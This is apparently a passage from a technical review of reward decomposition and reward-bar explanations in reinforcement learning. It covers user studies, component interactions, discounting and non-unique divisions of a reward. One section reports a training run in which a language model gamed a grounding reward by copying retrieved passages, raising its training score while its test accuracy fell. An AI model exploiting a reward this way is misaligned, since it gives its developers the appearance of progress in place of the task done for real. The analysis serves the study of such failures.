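In another hard case, an enemy tank was attacking a friendly city, but the agent attacked a fort. Most people expected it to save the city. Fewer than a quarter predicted the agent's choice at the hardest of these decisions, and about two thirds of those who did had seen reward bars. The bars could help because they show how many points the agent expects from destroying a fort.

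For each decision, the group with both explanations was given 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps. At three of the decisions, this group made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps.

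Some participants predicted the agent's action by imagining its next reward bars. People who saw only reward bars did this in an average of 3.5 of the 14 decisions, and they referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether reward bars help people predict actions.

### An agent that seemed afraid of harming its allies

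The reward bars did show something odd in the agent's values. Many of its attacks on enemies had large expected penalties for harming friendly forts, even though the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option.

Anderson and colleagues traced this to Sarsa, the learning algorithm they used. Sarsa is on-policy, so its values still included penalties for the random attacks on allies that the agent made while exploring.

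Eight participants noticed that the agent seemed afraid of harming its allies, and all eight had seen reward bars. The participant with the highest score also noticed that the agent assigned a positive value to its own destruction, and reasoned that the agent would otherwise have to attack its allies. So the bars made the fault visible, but the other 54 people who saw them didn't mention it.

### Working out what an agent cares about

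In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed people several agents and asked which of two reward components each agent gave more weight to, or whether it weighted both equally. After screening, 127 people answered questions about cars on a simulated motorway, and 159 others answered questions about Ms. Pac-Man agents.

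The researchers gave the agents different priorities by training them with different rewards. For example, a driver called "Fast and Furious" received a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. Participants saw either typical moments or decisive ones, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected reward. A method called HIGHLIGHTS selected the decisive moments. Participants saw the moments either as short videos without reward bars or as still images with them.

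Participants who saw reward bars were significantly better at identifying the agents' priorities in both environments (p < .02 for driving and p < .001 for Ms. Pac-Man), even though they saw no movement. Selecting decisive moments to show participants helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only among those who did not see the bars.

The task was harder when an agent's priorities were close. The table shows the share of correct answers in two such cases: whether the "Fast and Furious" driver preferred speed to changing lanes, and whether one Ms. Pac-Man agent preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills.

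| | Speed or changing lanes | Blue ghosts or pills |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments, no bars | 18% | 12% |
| Decisive moments, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Typical moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Decisive moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

These results are weak evidence for Septon and colleagues' view that decisive moments and reward bars work well together when priorities are close. With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and no group did better than that on the Ms. Pac-Man question. On the driving question, both groups with bars did better than guessing, but the difference between them is within the margin of error.

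Better performance did not make people more confident or satisfied. In the driving study, the ratings were about the same in all four groups. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, satisfaction was lowest among people who saw typical moments without bars (4.93 out of 7). It was between 5.34 and 5.39 in the other three groups, one of which also saw no bars.

### What counts as a correct answer?

In the driving study, the correct answers were based on the designers' reward settings, with the larger reward counting as the agent's higher priority. Septon and colleagues didn't use this rule for Ms. Pac-Man, because an agent's behaviour also depends on how often it can earn each reward. One of their agents received 1 for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost. They ranked ordinary pills as its top priority and ghosts as its lowest, because the maze contains so many ordinary pills.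 The driving study's rule would have given the reverse ranking.

For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers instead decided the correct answers by studying each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games. Reward bars chart Q-values, so people who saw them had some of the same evidence that determined the correct answers, and the test partly measures whether people can read a chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well.

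They also trained their agents with HRA's local-greedy target, so the bars may not describe what an agent would go on to do. Someone could use them to rank a driver's priorities correctly and still be wrong about where the car is heading.

Neither Anderson and colleagues nor Septon and colleagues tested the overall-greedy target, which Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend for explanations. The driving agents had a penalty for crashing, but the chart had no bar for it, so participants couldn't see when the risk of a crash had influenced a decision. Even a correct ranking of an agent's priorities would not show which of them, if any, are terminal values.

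### Combining reward bars with outcomes

Showing what happens after each action can make up for what the bars leave out. Amitai and colleagues tested this with COViz, which shows where a car would be after its chosen action and after its second choice. They used the same driving simulator and three of the same reward settings as Septon and colleagues, and again asked people to identify the agents' priorities. In the first study, each participant saw one type of explanation. In the second, each participant saw all three types in the table, each with a different agent.

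| | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, only a summary of the agent's behaviour | 31% | – |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, while bars and videos did not differ significantly. The first study is stronger evidence because participants in the second always saw the combination last, after they had practised with each explanation alone. The extra information may have helped because these participants had only three components to consider, unlike the group given both explanations in the strategy game.

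These results support the finding that reward bars help people identify priorities, but they are not fully independent evidence because Septon and Amir worked on both papers. It is also unclear which answer the researchers counted as correct for the agent where the combination helped participants most. That agent received 8 for the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes, but the paper's discussion calls changing lanes its first preference.

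In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and colleagues (2023) changed images from a game to show what would have made the agent act differently. In a rough comparison, their participants scored only about 10% less on average than people who saw reward bars in the study by Septon and colleagues. This method works on agents that have already been trained, whereas reward bars require designers to build the agent with separate values from the start. However, participants liked the changed images less, even though they helped.

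Research on other applications provides less evidence about reward bars. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) adapts them to robots whose original reward records only success or failure, by basing components on properties of objects such as shape and colour. *xSRL* (2024) gives agents for safe navigation separate values for the task and for risk. Its study of 270 people compares explanations of single decisions, explanations of whole policies and a combination of the two, so it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the value. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tests text and audio explanations in a cooperative cooking game, but not reward bars.

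### Feeling informed and being right

In the second study by Amitai and colleagues, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination of bars and videos last, although it gave the best results. One participant called it too confusing. In the first study, the group without explanations had the lowest score but the highest average satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

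Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch with a different test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Because each agent was rewarded for only one goal, the researchers didn't have to judge which of several reward components mattered most.

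People shown videos of the agent in similar situations answered 53% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. People shown a forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards, split by time step but not by component, answered 34.9% correctly. Most of that small advantage over guessing came from the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign alone. Reward bars might work better on this test because each bar is labelled with what its reward is for.

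Participants said they were confident or very confident in 180 of their 400 answers based on the reward forecast, but only 37% of those answers were correct.

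## What do separate component values hide about interactions?

Even when read correctly, reward bars show only one average per component. They leave out most of how the components affect one another. The simplest omission occurs when the true reward is not a sum of the components.

### Rewards that require two things at once

Suppose a developer wants a language model to answer questions correctly and to ground its answers in documents it finds. An answer earns a reward of 10 if it is both correct and grounded, and 0 otherwise. The developer then splits this reward into two components, giving 5 for a correct answer and 5 for a grounded one. A model that copies out a passage without answering the question now gets 5 every time. A model that searches properly, and gives an answer that is both correct and grounded 40% of the time and neither otherwise, averages 4. Training on the split reward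 therefore favours copying, which earns nothing under the original reward.

A third component, worth −5 whenever exactly one of the two conditions holds, can restore the original totals. The copied passage then gets 5 for grounding and −5 for the interaction, which is the right total, but the new bar shows little more than that the grounding bar was misleading. The developer could instead use a single component worth 10 when both conditions hold, but then the reward would no longer be decomposed.

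*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a real training run that went wrong in this way. A 4-billion-parameter model was learning to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. Two were the answer's F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well it matches the reference answer, and a reward for its overlap with the retrieved passages. The other three were penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed search commands.

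At step 500, the model answered about 26.8% of the test questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88%, but it got only 19.9% of the test questions right. Training collapsed around step 1,302, with responses hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the problem was the reward rather than the limit. Verma writes that the model had learned to search a lot, but at step 1,000 it searched only about once per question. The grounding reward is a more likely cause, since a model can earn it by repeating words from whatever passage it finds.

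Verma's repair was to multiply the other four parts by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$\text{reward}=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\bigl(\text{grounding}-\text{penalties}\bigr)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and the grounding reward and penalties keep their weights. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, which therefore no longer receives any grounding reward. It is 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

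Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploitation. In a later comparison, however, a model trained on the plain sum did worse but didn't collapse, so the gate can't be the only thing that prevents a collapse. The additional parts also helped, since a model trained on F1 alone flooded the search tool with queries and collapsed by about step 600. Verma warns that the gate fails on very hard tasks, because if almost every answer is wrong, it stays closed and the model learns nothing from the other parts. The formula also switches off the penalties, so a completely wrong answer scores zero whether the model searched once or fifty times.

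Verma used variants of GRPO, which learns no component values, but an agent with component values would have had the same problem because it would have predicted the same five parts. The gated reward is still a sum, with parts such as "grounding, if correct". A bar for that part would be hard to read because perfect grounding counts more than twice as much for a perfect answer as for one with an F1 score of 0.5. If the bar fell, the model could be grounding its answers less well or getting fewer of them right.

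### A penalty with no bar can still decide the route

Components also affect one another when the reward really is a sum, because they all shape the policy that each component value assumes. Suppose the delivery robot has one component for delivery and one for damage, with no discounting. By the main road it delivers late, for a reward of 5. The river road leads to a ford, where the robot has two choices. It can wade across and deliver on time, for 10, with water damage of −12. Or it can go round by a bridge and deliver very late, for 3. A trained robot would use the bridge, since 3 beats −2, so its values at the depot are:

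| | Delivery | Damage | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| River road, then bridge | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The robot takes the main road. Both damage values are zero, so deleting the damage column leaves the preference unchanged. But a robot retrained without the damage penalty would wade across the ford to earn 10, so it would take the river road. The penalty therefore determines which road the robot takes, even though the robot expects no damage on either. Its effect appears in the delivery column, where the river road is worth only 3 because the penalty rules out the ford.

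The ideal measure of influence that MacGlashan and colleagues define would detect this, because it compares the agent with one retrained without the component. Their practical measure uses the current component values, which favour the main road at the depot with or without the damage penalty, so the measured influence there is zero. At the ford, the same calculation would show the penalty's effect, because the delivery value is 10 for wading and only 3 for the bridge. But the trained robot never goes to the ford, so a designer who watches only its usual trips would miss this effect.

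An agent that takes the reward weights as an input partly solves this problem. With the network that Nauman and colleagues trained, a designer can change a weight and see how the behaviour changes, without retraining. The robot would switch roads once the weight on damage fell below 5/12 (about 0.42), which is within the range of 0.25 to 4 that they used. However, the network never trains with a weight of zero, so its response to a deleted component is an extrapolation. It also learns from experience gathered under the original reward, and a robot with that reward would seldom have tried the ford. Nauman and colleagues found that exploring under varied rewards made the agent easier to steer but somewhat reduced its performance on the original reward.

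### What a power pellet is worth

In Ms. Pac-Man, eating one object changes the reward available from others. A power pellet is worth 50 points and turns the ghosts blue. The first blue ghost eaten is worth 200 points, and the next three are worth 400, 800 and 1,600. A player who eats the pellet and then two ghosts gains 650 points, but only 50 of them count toward the pellet's component.

If every component value uses the full state and is estimated for the agent's actual policy, the other 600 points appear under the blue ghosts. The bars for ordinary ghosts also improve, since a blue ghost can't kill the player. The total is correct, leaving discounting aside, but reading the pellet's own bar as the full value of eating the pellet would underestimate that value by a factor of 13.

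HRA left out this part of the value entirely. Van Seijen and colleagues set each object's value to zero when the object was not on the screen. Blue ghosts appear only after the player eats a power pellet, so the agent valued the power pellet at five times an ordinary pellet and gave it no credit for the ghosts. HRA still scored well, perhaps because a player has to eat every pellet to finish a level.

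A component's value function can be wrong if its input leaves out the parts of the state that other components depend on. Suppose an agent in a corridor has a fruit two squares to its left, and half the time there is another fruit one square to its right. If the right-hand fruit is there, the agent eats it first and reaches the left-hand one after four moves, so at γ = 0.9 the left-hand fruit is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Otherwise it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. If the left-hand fruit's value function takes only the positions of the agent and that fruit as input, it must give the same estimate in both situations. The best single estimate is the average, 0.73, which is too high when the right-hand fruit is there and too low when it isn't.

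Under the overall-greedy target, components that receive only part of the state may also predict different next actions. The sum of their values then no longer matches the value of any single policy, so the optimality proof by Laroche and colleagues no longer applies.

Laroche and colleagues also show that ignoring such interactions can make values easier to learn. In one experiment, the agent must collect five fruits on a 5 × 5 grid. The conventional optimal value depends on the best of the 120 possible orders for visiting them, while the sum of the local-greedy values depends only on each fruit's distance from the agent. With perfect values, the conventional target leads to much better behaviour. But when they trained a network on 1,000 example positions with the correct values supplied, the conventional value was harder to learn than the local-greedy sum, even when the network learned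 that sum as a single number. Much of the extra difficulty comes from the interactions between fruits, which the local-greedy values leave out. Learning a separate value for each of the 25 possible fruit positions made training faster still.

### Averages don't show what happens together

Even when the policy is fixed and every component sees the full state, a component value is only a mean. Suppose two components each bring 0 or 10 with equal chance. Their component values are 5 and 5 in every row of this table:

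| How the components vary | Possible totals | Variance of the total | Expected value of the smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0 or 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Independently | 0, 10 or 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Always oppositely | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of the total is the sum of the two components' variances plus twice their *covariance*, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Each component's variance is 25 in every row, but the covariance is 25 in the first row, 0 in the second and −25 in the third. Learning the full distribution of each component separately would not reveal the covariance, because each component is a coin toss between 0 and 10 in all three rows.

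The last column shows the value of a reward that requires two things at once. If a correct answer earns 10 and a grounded answer earns 10, the smaller of the two component rewards is 10 only when the answer is both correct and grounded. Two models could have the same values for correctness and grounding even if one gives answers that are both correct and grounded half the time and the other never does.

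To recover this information, an agent has to learn the *joint* distribution of the component totals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, do this with a method called MD3QN. They treat the discounted totals of all the components as one random vector **Z**, which satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

$$\mathbf Z(s,a)\;\overset{D}{=}\;\mathbf r+\gamma\,\mathbf Z(s',a')$$

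The D means that the two sides have the same distribution, and **r** lists the reward from each component. The network produces a set of sample vectors for each action instead of one value per component. Suppose its samples for the next state are (10, 10) and (0, 0), the agent has received a reward of (1, 0), and γ is 0.9. The learning target consists of (10, 9) and (1, 0). The update keeps each pair together, which preserves the relationship between the components.

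The network then adjusts its samples for the current state to resemble the target samples. Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch with the *maximum mean discrepancy*. To compute it, they average the similarity between points within each set, add the two averages, and subtract twice the average similarity between points from different sets. With a suitable measure of similarity, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

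Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated exact Bellman updates converge to the true joint distribution, with each update multiplying the distance to it by at most γ. When the agent also improves its policy, they prove only that the expected composite value converges to the optimum. A stronger result would face the same problem with ties as drQ, since two equally good actions can bring very different mixtures of rewards.

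MD3QN still picks the action with the highest expected total, so it would rank the first and last rows of the table equally. Zhang and colleagues learn the joint distribution because they expect the richer prediction task to give the network better internal features. They report that MD3QN models the joint distributions accurately and outperforms HRA on Atari games. Part of that advantage may come from the target, which uses the overall-greedy next action in MD3QN and the local-greedy one in their version of HRA.

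Later researchers have used such distributions to make decisions. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Wiltzer and colleagues that extends successor features from averages to distributions, which researchers can use to assess how risky a policy is under a new reward without further learning. The paper also describes a set of policies, introduced by Röpke and colleagues in 2023, that is meant to contain the best policy for any user, including users who care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

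### When a sum of totals is the wrong measure

A user may care about a non-linear function of the component totals, such as the smallest of them. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy averages 1.5 per step on each of two objectives and another averages 1 on each, yet the first has a utility of zero in every episode. This can happen if, for instance, the user values only the smaller total, and a coin toss at the start of each episode decides which objective brings 3 per step while the other brings nothing.

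Which policy is better depends on when the user applies the utility function u. If **G** is the vector of totals from one episode, the two main options are

$$u\bigl(\mathbb E[\mathbf G]\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E\bigl[u(\mathbf G)\bigr]$$

A company that repeats a process thousands of times may care about the utility of the average outcome, u(𝔼[**G**]), while a patient who will have a treatment once cares about the average utility of single outcomes, 𝔼[u(**G**)]. The two are equal when u is a weighted sum, the only case that ordinary reward decomposition covers. Component values are the entries of 𝔼[**G**], so they are enough to calculate u(𝔼[**G**]) for a given policy but not 𝔼[u(**G**)].

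Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that a non-linear utility can't be divided into a part for the immediate reward and a part for the future, so the Bellman equation no longer holds. Suppose an agent collects dollars and euros, and its user values only the smaller of the two totals. The agent can take either 10 euros or 6 of each currency. If it already has 10 dollars, taking the euros brings the smaller total to 10, while taking the mixture brings it to 6. If it has nothing, the euros leave the smaller total at 0, while the mixture raises it to 6. The best action depends on what the agent has already collected, so a value based only on the agent's current location can't identify that action.

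Several non-linear effects can apply at once. Mertens and colleagues simulate a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances, with each worker's dose as a reward component. Harm rises steeply around a daily dose of 25 and around a monthly dose of 400. If more skilled workers always do more toxic tasks, the daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8 before random variation. All are below 25, but the most skilled worker accumulates 525 in a 30-day month, which is above 400.

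An agent trained only on daily harm kept the workers on these tasks. An agent trained on the harm from each month's total rotated them, which kept everyone near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. When Mertens and colleagues applied the monthly harm function to long-run average doses, or combined all three measures, the agent protected two workers at the expense of the least experienced. They take this as a sign that not everyone can be safe. The doses support this, but only narrowly, since the most even rota possible would give each worker about 406 a month. The researchers ran each method only three times and present the experiment as an illustration. It shows how much the choice of time span can change the policy when the components stay the same.

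### Components with different discount factors

A sum can also fail because the components discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play brings 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two component values gives these totals:

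| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and never starts working. This is the worst plan in the table, even though the agent calculated every value correctly.

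Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights can prevent this in general. The proof assumes three things about the agent's overall preferences: they obey the standard axioms of expected utility, the agent is indifferent between two options whenever every component is, and preferences don't reverse just because time has passed. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the first two requirements imply that the composite value is a weighted sum of the component values. The third implies that the composite value satisfies a Bellman equation with its own discount factor γ. Suppose that tomorrow's value rises by one unit for component 1 only. Today's composite value then rises by w₁γ₁ according to the weighted sum, but by γw₁ according to the composite's Bellman equation. So γ must equal γ₁, and by the same argument it must equal γ₂, which is impossible if γ₁ and γ₂ differ.

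To keep to its plan, the agent can change the weights over time, multiplying the weight of component i by γᵢ/γ after each step. If γ is 0.9, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.56 after the first day, while the weight on work stays at 1. A second day of play would then be worth 0.28, less than the 0.3 from working, so the agent chooses work, as planned. The agent's state needs only one extra number per component.

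The repair leaves two choices to the designer. The first is the overall discount factor, which the theorem doesn't determine and which Pitis regards as a question about values rather than mathematics. The second is whether to keep the agent bound to its initial preferences, as the changing weights do. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade gradually, which makes the agent somewhat less consistent.

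### How far richer components help

A defender of reward decomposition can reply that the additive form is less restrictive than these examples suggest, since each component can be any function of the state. Mertens and colleagues describe the extreme case, with one component per state that is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. If each component's weight is the reward for its state, the weighted sum reproduces any reward that depends only on the state. It can therefore represent a reward for answers that are both correct and grounded, or the harm from a single day's dose.

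This settles what a sum can *represent*, but it does little for explanation. With one component per state, a component value is the expected discounted time the agent will spend in that state, and Pac-Boy would need about 10²⁸ bars, one for each state. Even with richer components, each component value is still an average under one policy, so the robot's damage bar at the depot would still be zero.

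A designer can train an agent to maximize the utility of an episode's component totals by adding the running totals to the state and rewarding the agent for each change in utility. For example, if utility is the smaller of the dollar and euro totals, an agent with 10 dollars that takes 10 euros receives a reward of 10, because the smaller total rises from 0 to 10. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the final totals. Cai and colleagues showed in 2023 how to turn such a problem into an ordinary one with a larger state and a single reward. However, the reward of 10 in this example belongs to neither currency alone, since the agent needed both to earn it.

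When the user cares about the utility of the average totals, sometimes no reward function can represent their preferences. Suppose the user wants the smaller of their average dollars and average euros to be as large as possible. One policy always brings 10 dollars and another always brings 10 euros, so the smaller average is 0 for each. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them averages 5 of each currency, so the user prefers the coin toss to either policy. But the coin toss's expected reward is always halfway between those of the two policies, so no reward function can rank it above both, whatever its components.

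## Is there one right way to divide a reward?

Any reward can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, as van Seijen and colleagues remarked. This freedom helped them make learning easier, but it is a problem for anyone who uses component values to explain an agent's choices, because two decompositions of the same reward can lead to opposite explanations of the same choice.

The delivery robot's toll is enough to show this. So far the toll of 3 on the short route has counted as travel, like the running costs on the long one. Suppose the designer deducts the toll from the delivery payment instead:

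| | Delivery | Travel | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toll under travel** | | | |
| Short route | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Long route | 8.1 | −1.9 | 6.2 |
| Long minus short | −0.9 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| **Toll under delivery** | | | |
| Short route | 9 − 3 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Long route | 8.1 | −1.9 | 6.2 |
| Long minus short | +2.1 | −1.9 | +0.2 |

If the toll counts toward the travel component, the robot seems to accept a later delivery to save on travel. If it counts toward the delivery component, the robot seems to accept higher travel costs for a better-paid delivery. The component values are correct in both cases, and the robot receives the same total reward at every step and takes the same road.

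### Which transfers leave the explanations alone?

The toll is one case of a *transfer between components*. Suppose the designer adds an amount g(s,a,s′) to component 1 and subtracts it from component 2, where both have weight 1. (With other weights, the amounts are g/w₁ and g/w₂.) The composite reward doesn't change, so neither does the best policy. Let G be the value of the transferred amounts under the agent's policy π:

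$$G^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}g(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\right]$$

By linearity of expectation, component 1's value rises by G and component 2's falls by G. In the reward difference explanation (RDX) for actions a₁ and a₂, the entry for component 1 therefore changes by

$$G^{\pi}(s,a_1)-G^{\pi}(s,a_2)$$

and the entry for component 2 changes by the opposite amount. For the toll, G is −3 on the short route and 0 on the long one, so the delivery entry rises by 3 and the travel entry falls by 3.

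Every RDX survives the transfer exactly when G doesn't depend on the action. In that case, G is some function of the state alone, which we can write as −Φ(s). Putting this into the Bellman equation for g gives −Φ(s) = 𝔼[g(s,a,s′)] − γ𝔼[Φ(s′)], or

$$\mathbb{E}[g(s,a,s')]=\mathbb{E}[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)]$$

for every state and action. The converse also holds. If g has this form, the discounted sum telescopes: each γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ of the next step, and only −Φ(s) from the starting state remains. (Φ must be bounded, and zero once an episode has ended.) The condition doesn't mention π, so a transfer that preserves the explanations of one policy preserves those of every policy.

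The expression γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is known as *potential-based shaping*, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines it in this form. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term to an agent's whole reward leaves its optimal policies unchanged, a result restated in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A transfer doesn't affect the policy, whatever its form, because the composite reward stays the same. Here the potential form preserves the explanations. Only the average of g over next states has to have this form. Both papers use the term *S′-redistribution* for changes that leave that average the same.

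If the designer counts a fixed fee of 2 for leaving the depot under delivery instead of travel, the delivery values fall to 7 and 6.1 and the travel values rise to −1 and 0.1. The differences are still −0.9 and +1.1, but the long route now has a positive travel value, as if driving earned money. The reward bars in the user studies show component values rather than differences, so even a transfer that preserves every RDX can change what people see.

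Moving a constant amount per step from one component to another is harmless if the task never ends. But the robot's task does end, and its long route has one more step than its short one, so moving 1 per step from travel to delivery raises the delivery entry by 0.81, from −0.9 to −0.09.

There is no limit to how far transfers can change an explanation. For a given policy, choose any function G of states and actions, and set

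$$g(s,a)=G(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[G(s',\pi(s'))]$$

The value of g is then G, by the Bellman equation. A designer could therefore give delivery any component values, as long as travel's values change to keep the totals the same. Moving 100.9 from travel to delivery on the first step of the long route would give delivery +100 and travel −99.8, which still add up to +0.2.

All this assumes that the components share one policy. Under HRA's local-greedy target, a transfer can also change the agent's behaviour. In the two-goal problem, an agent with one component per goal stays put forever. If the designer moves the reward for goal 2 into the component for goal 1, staying is worth 0.9 instead of 1.8, and the agent goes to a goal. Potential-based transfers still don't change the agent's behaviour, because subtracting Φ(s) from every action's value doesn't change which action is best for a component.

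### Mixing whole components

Designers can also combine components in fixed proportions. Let **r** be the list of component rewards, **w** the list of weights and A any invertible matrix. Replace them with

$$\mathbf r'=A\,\mathbf r,\qquad \mathbf w'=(A^{-1})^{\top}\mathbf w$$

The composite reward is unchanged, since **w**′·**r**′ = **w**·A⁻¹A**r** = **w**·**r**. For any fixed policy, the component values transform in the same way as the rewards, so the new values are A times the old ones.

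For example, the designer could replace delivery with "delivery plus twice travel" and keep travel as the other component. Travel then needs a weight of −1 to restore the original sum. The entries for the long route become −0.9 + 2 × 1.1 = +1.3 for the mixture and −1.1 for travel, so the saving on travel now counts against the route that achieves it.

Some matrices preserve every entry. Reordering the components only reorders the bars, and changing a component's units has no effect, because counting delivery in cents multiplies its value by 100 and divides its weight by 100. If the agent's choices vary enough to tell the components apart, these are the only mixtures that preserve every entry. Mixing can't reproduce the change to the toll, however, because it can't separate the toll from the running costs.

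### What could single out one division?

A designer who never splits the toll, the running costs or the delivery payment can still sort them into two components in three ways:

| One component | Other component | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery payment | Toll and running costs | −0.9 and +1.1 |
| Delivery payment and toll | Running costs | +2.1 and −1.9 |
| Delivery payment and running costs | Toll | −2.8 and +3.0 |

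Juozapaitis and colleagues ask that components be meaningful to people. This rules out artificial divisions such as the transfer of 100.9, but all three groupings could make sense to somebody. A fleet manager would group the toll with the running costs, a firm that quotes customers a price net of tolls would group it with the payment, and a road authority would want it on its own.

Researchers also divide the same reward in different ways. Juozapaitis and colleagues divide the Lunar Lander reward into eight components, while MacGlashan and colleagues use nine because they count each leg separately. The difference is minor because the entry for a merged component is the sum of the entries for its parts. However, merging can hide a conflict between those parts.

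MacGlashan and colleagues took their nine components from their simulators, which already calculated the reward as a sum, and passed the separate terms to the agent. This determines the decomposition for any one program, but another programmer could have included the toll in the travel-cost function or subtracted it from the payment. Rewriting the code this way would change the explanation but not the robot's behavior. TalkToAgent, by Kim and colleagues, has a language model choose the decomposition. The prompt includes the reward code, a short description of the system, and an instruction to decompose the reward correctly, but it doesn't define a correct decomposition.

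Some divisions only make the numbers easier to work with. Fatemi and Tavakoli describe splitting rewards by sign, splitting them by size so that large rewards don't swamp small ones, and using several copies of the same reward with weights that add up to 1. Splitting the robot's rewards by sign separates the payment from all the costs, which gives the first explanation in the table. Splitting them by size, with 1 as the boundary, separates the running costs from the toll and the payment, which gives the second.

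Van Seijen and colleagues recommend components that each depend on only a few state variables. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe how rewards can be stored in fewer table entries when features contribute to the reward independently. With ten yes-or-no features, a full table of rewards has 1,024 entries, while ten separate tables have 20 in total. An algorithm in *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires each reward component to depend on a single part of the state.

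If the robot's payment depends only on the parcel and its costs depend only on the road, this criterion groups the toll with the other travel costs, because any other grouping has a component that depends on both. But if the toll applies only to vehicles carrying a parcel, it depends on both variables, and the count is the same whether the toll is grouped with the payment or with the running costs. The answer also depends on which variables the designer chose to describe the state.

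A designer might instead choose components that stay useful when the task changes. If the toll rises from 3 to 5, a designer who has kept it separate can multiply its weight by 5/3. No change of weights gives the right rewards under the other two groupings. Similarly, the running costs should be separate if the price of fuel is likely to change, and the payment should be separate if customers may renegotiate it. A designer who expects all three changes needs three components.

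*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds on this idea, since a new task needs only new weights on the same features. But an invertible mixture of the features covers exactly the same tasks, so to rule out mixtures, the designer has to require that each expected change affect only one weight. This determines the components, up to their units, only once someone has decided which changes to expect.

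Another possible test is whether the agent can control each component separately. *SLAC* (2025) concerns robots that must, for example, drive to a place without collisions while holding an object upright. The method learns which dimensions of the robot's action affect which reward terms, and leaves the irrelevant dimensions out of each component value's input. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also learns one component value for each separately controlled part of the environment, using rewards that the method generates itself. The delivery robot makes a single choice that determines the toll, the running costs and the delivery time together, so it has no separate controls to match with components.

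### Learning components that an agent can pursue separately

Several researchers have tried to learn the division from the total reward alone. Their methods all need an extra constraint, because otherwise a network can match the total by giving every component an equal share or by giving one component all of it.

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for components that an agent can collect one at a time. Let Uᵢ(πⱼ) be the expected discounted total of component i under the policy that is best for component j. They maximise

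$$J=\sum_i U_i(\pi_i)-\sum_{i\neq j}U_i(\pi_j)$$

averaged over starting states. The score is high if each policy collects a lot of its own component and little of the others. An equal split scores badly because every policy collects every component.

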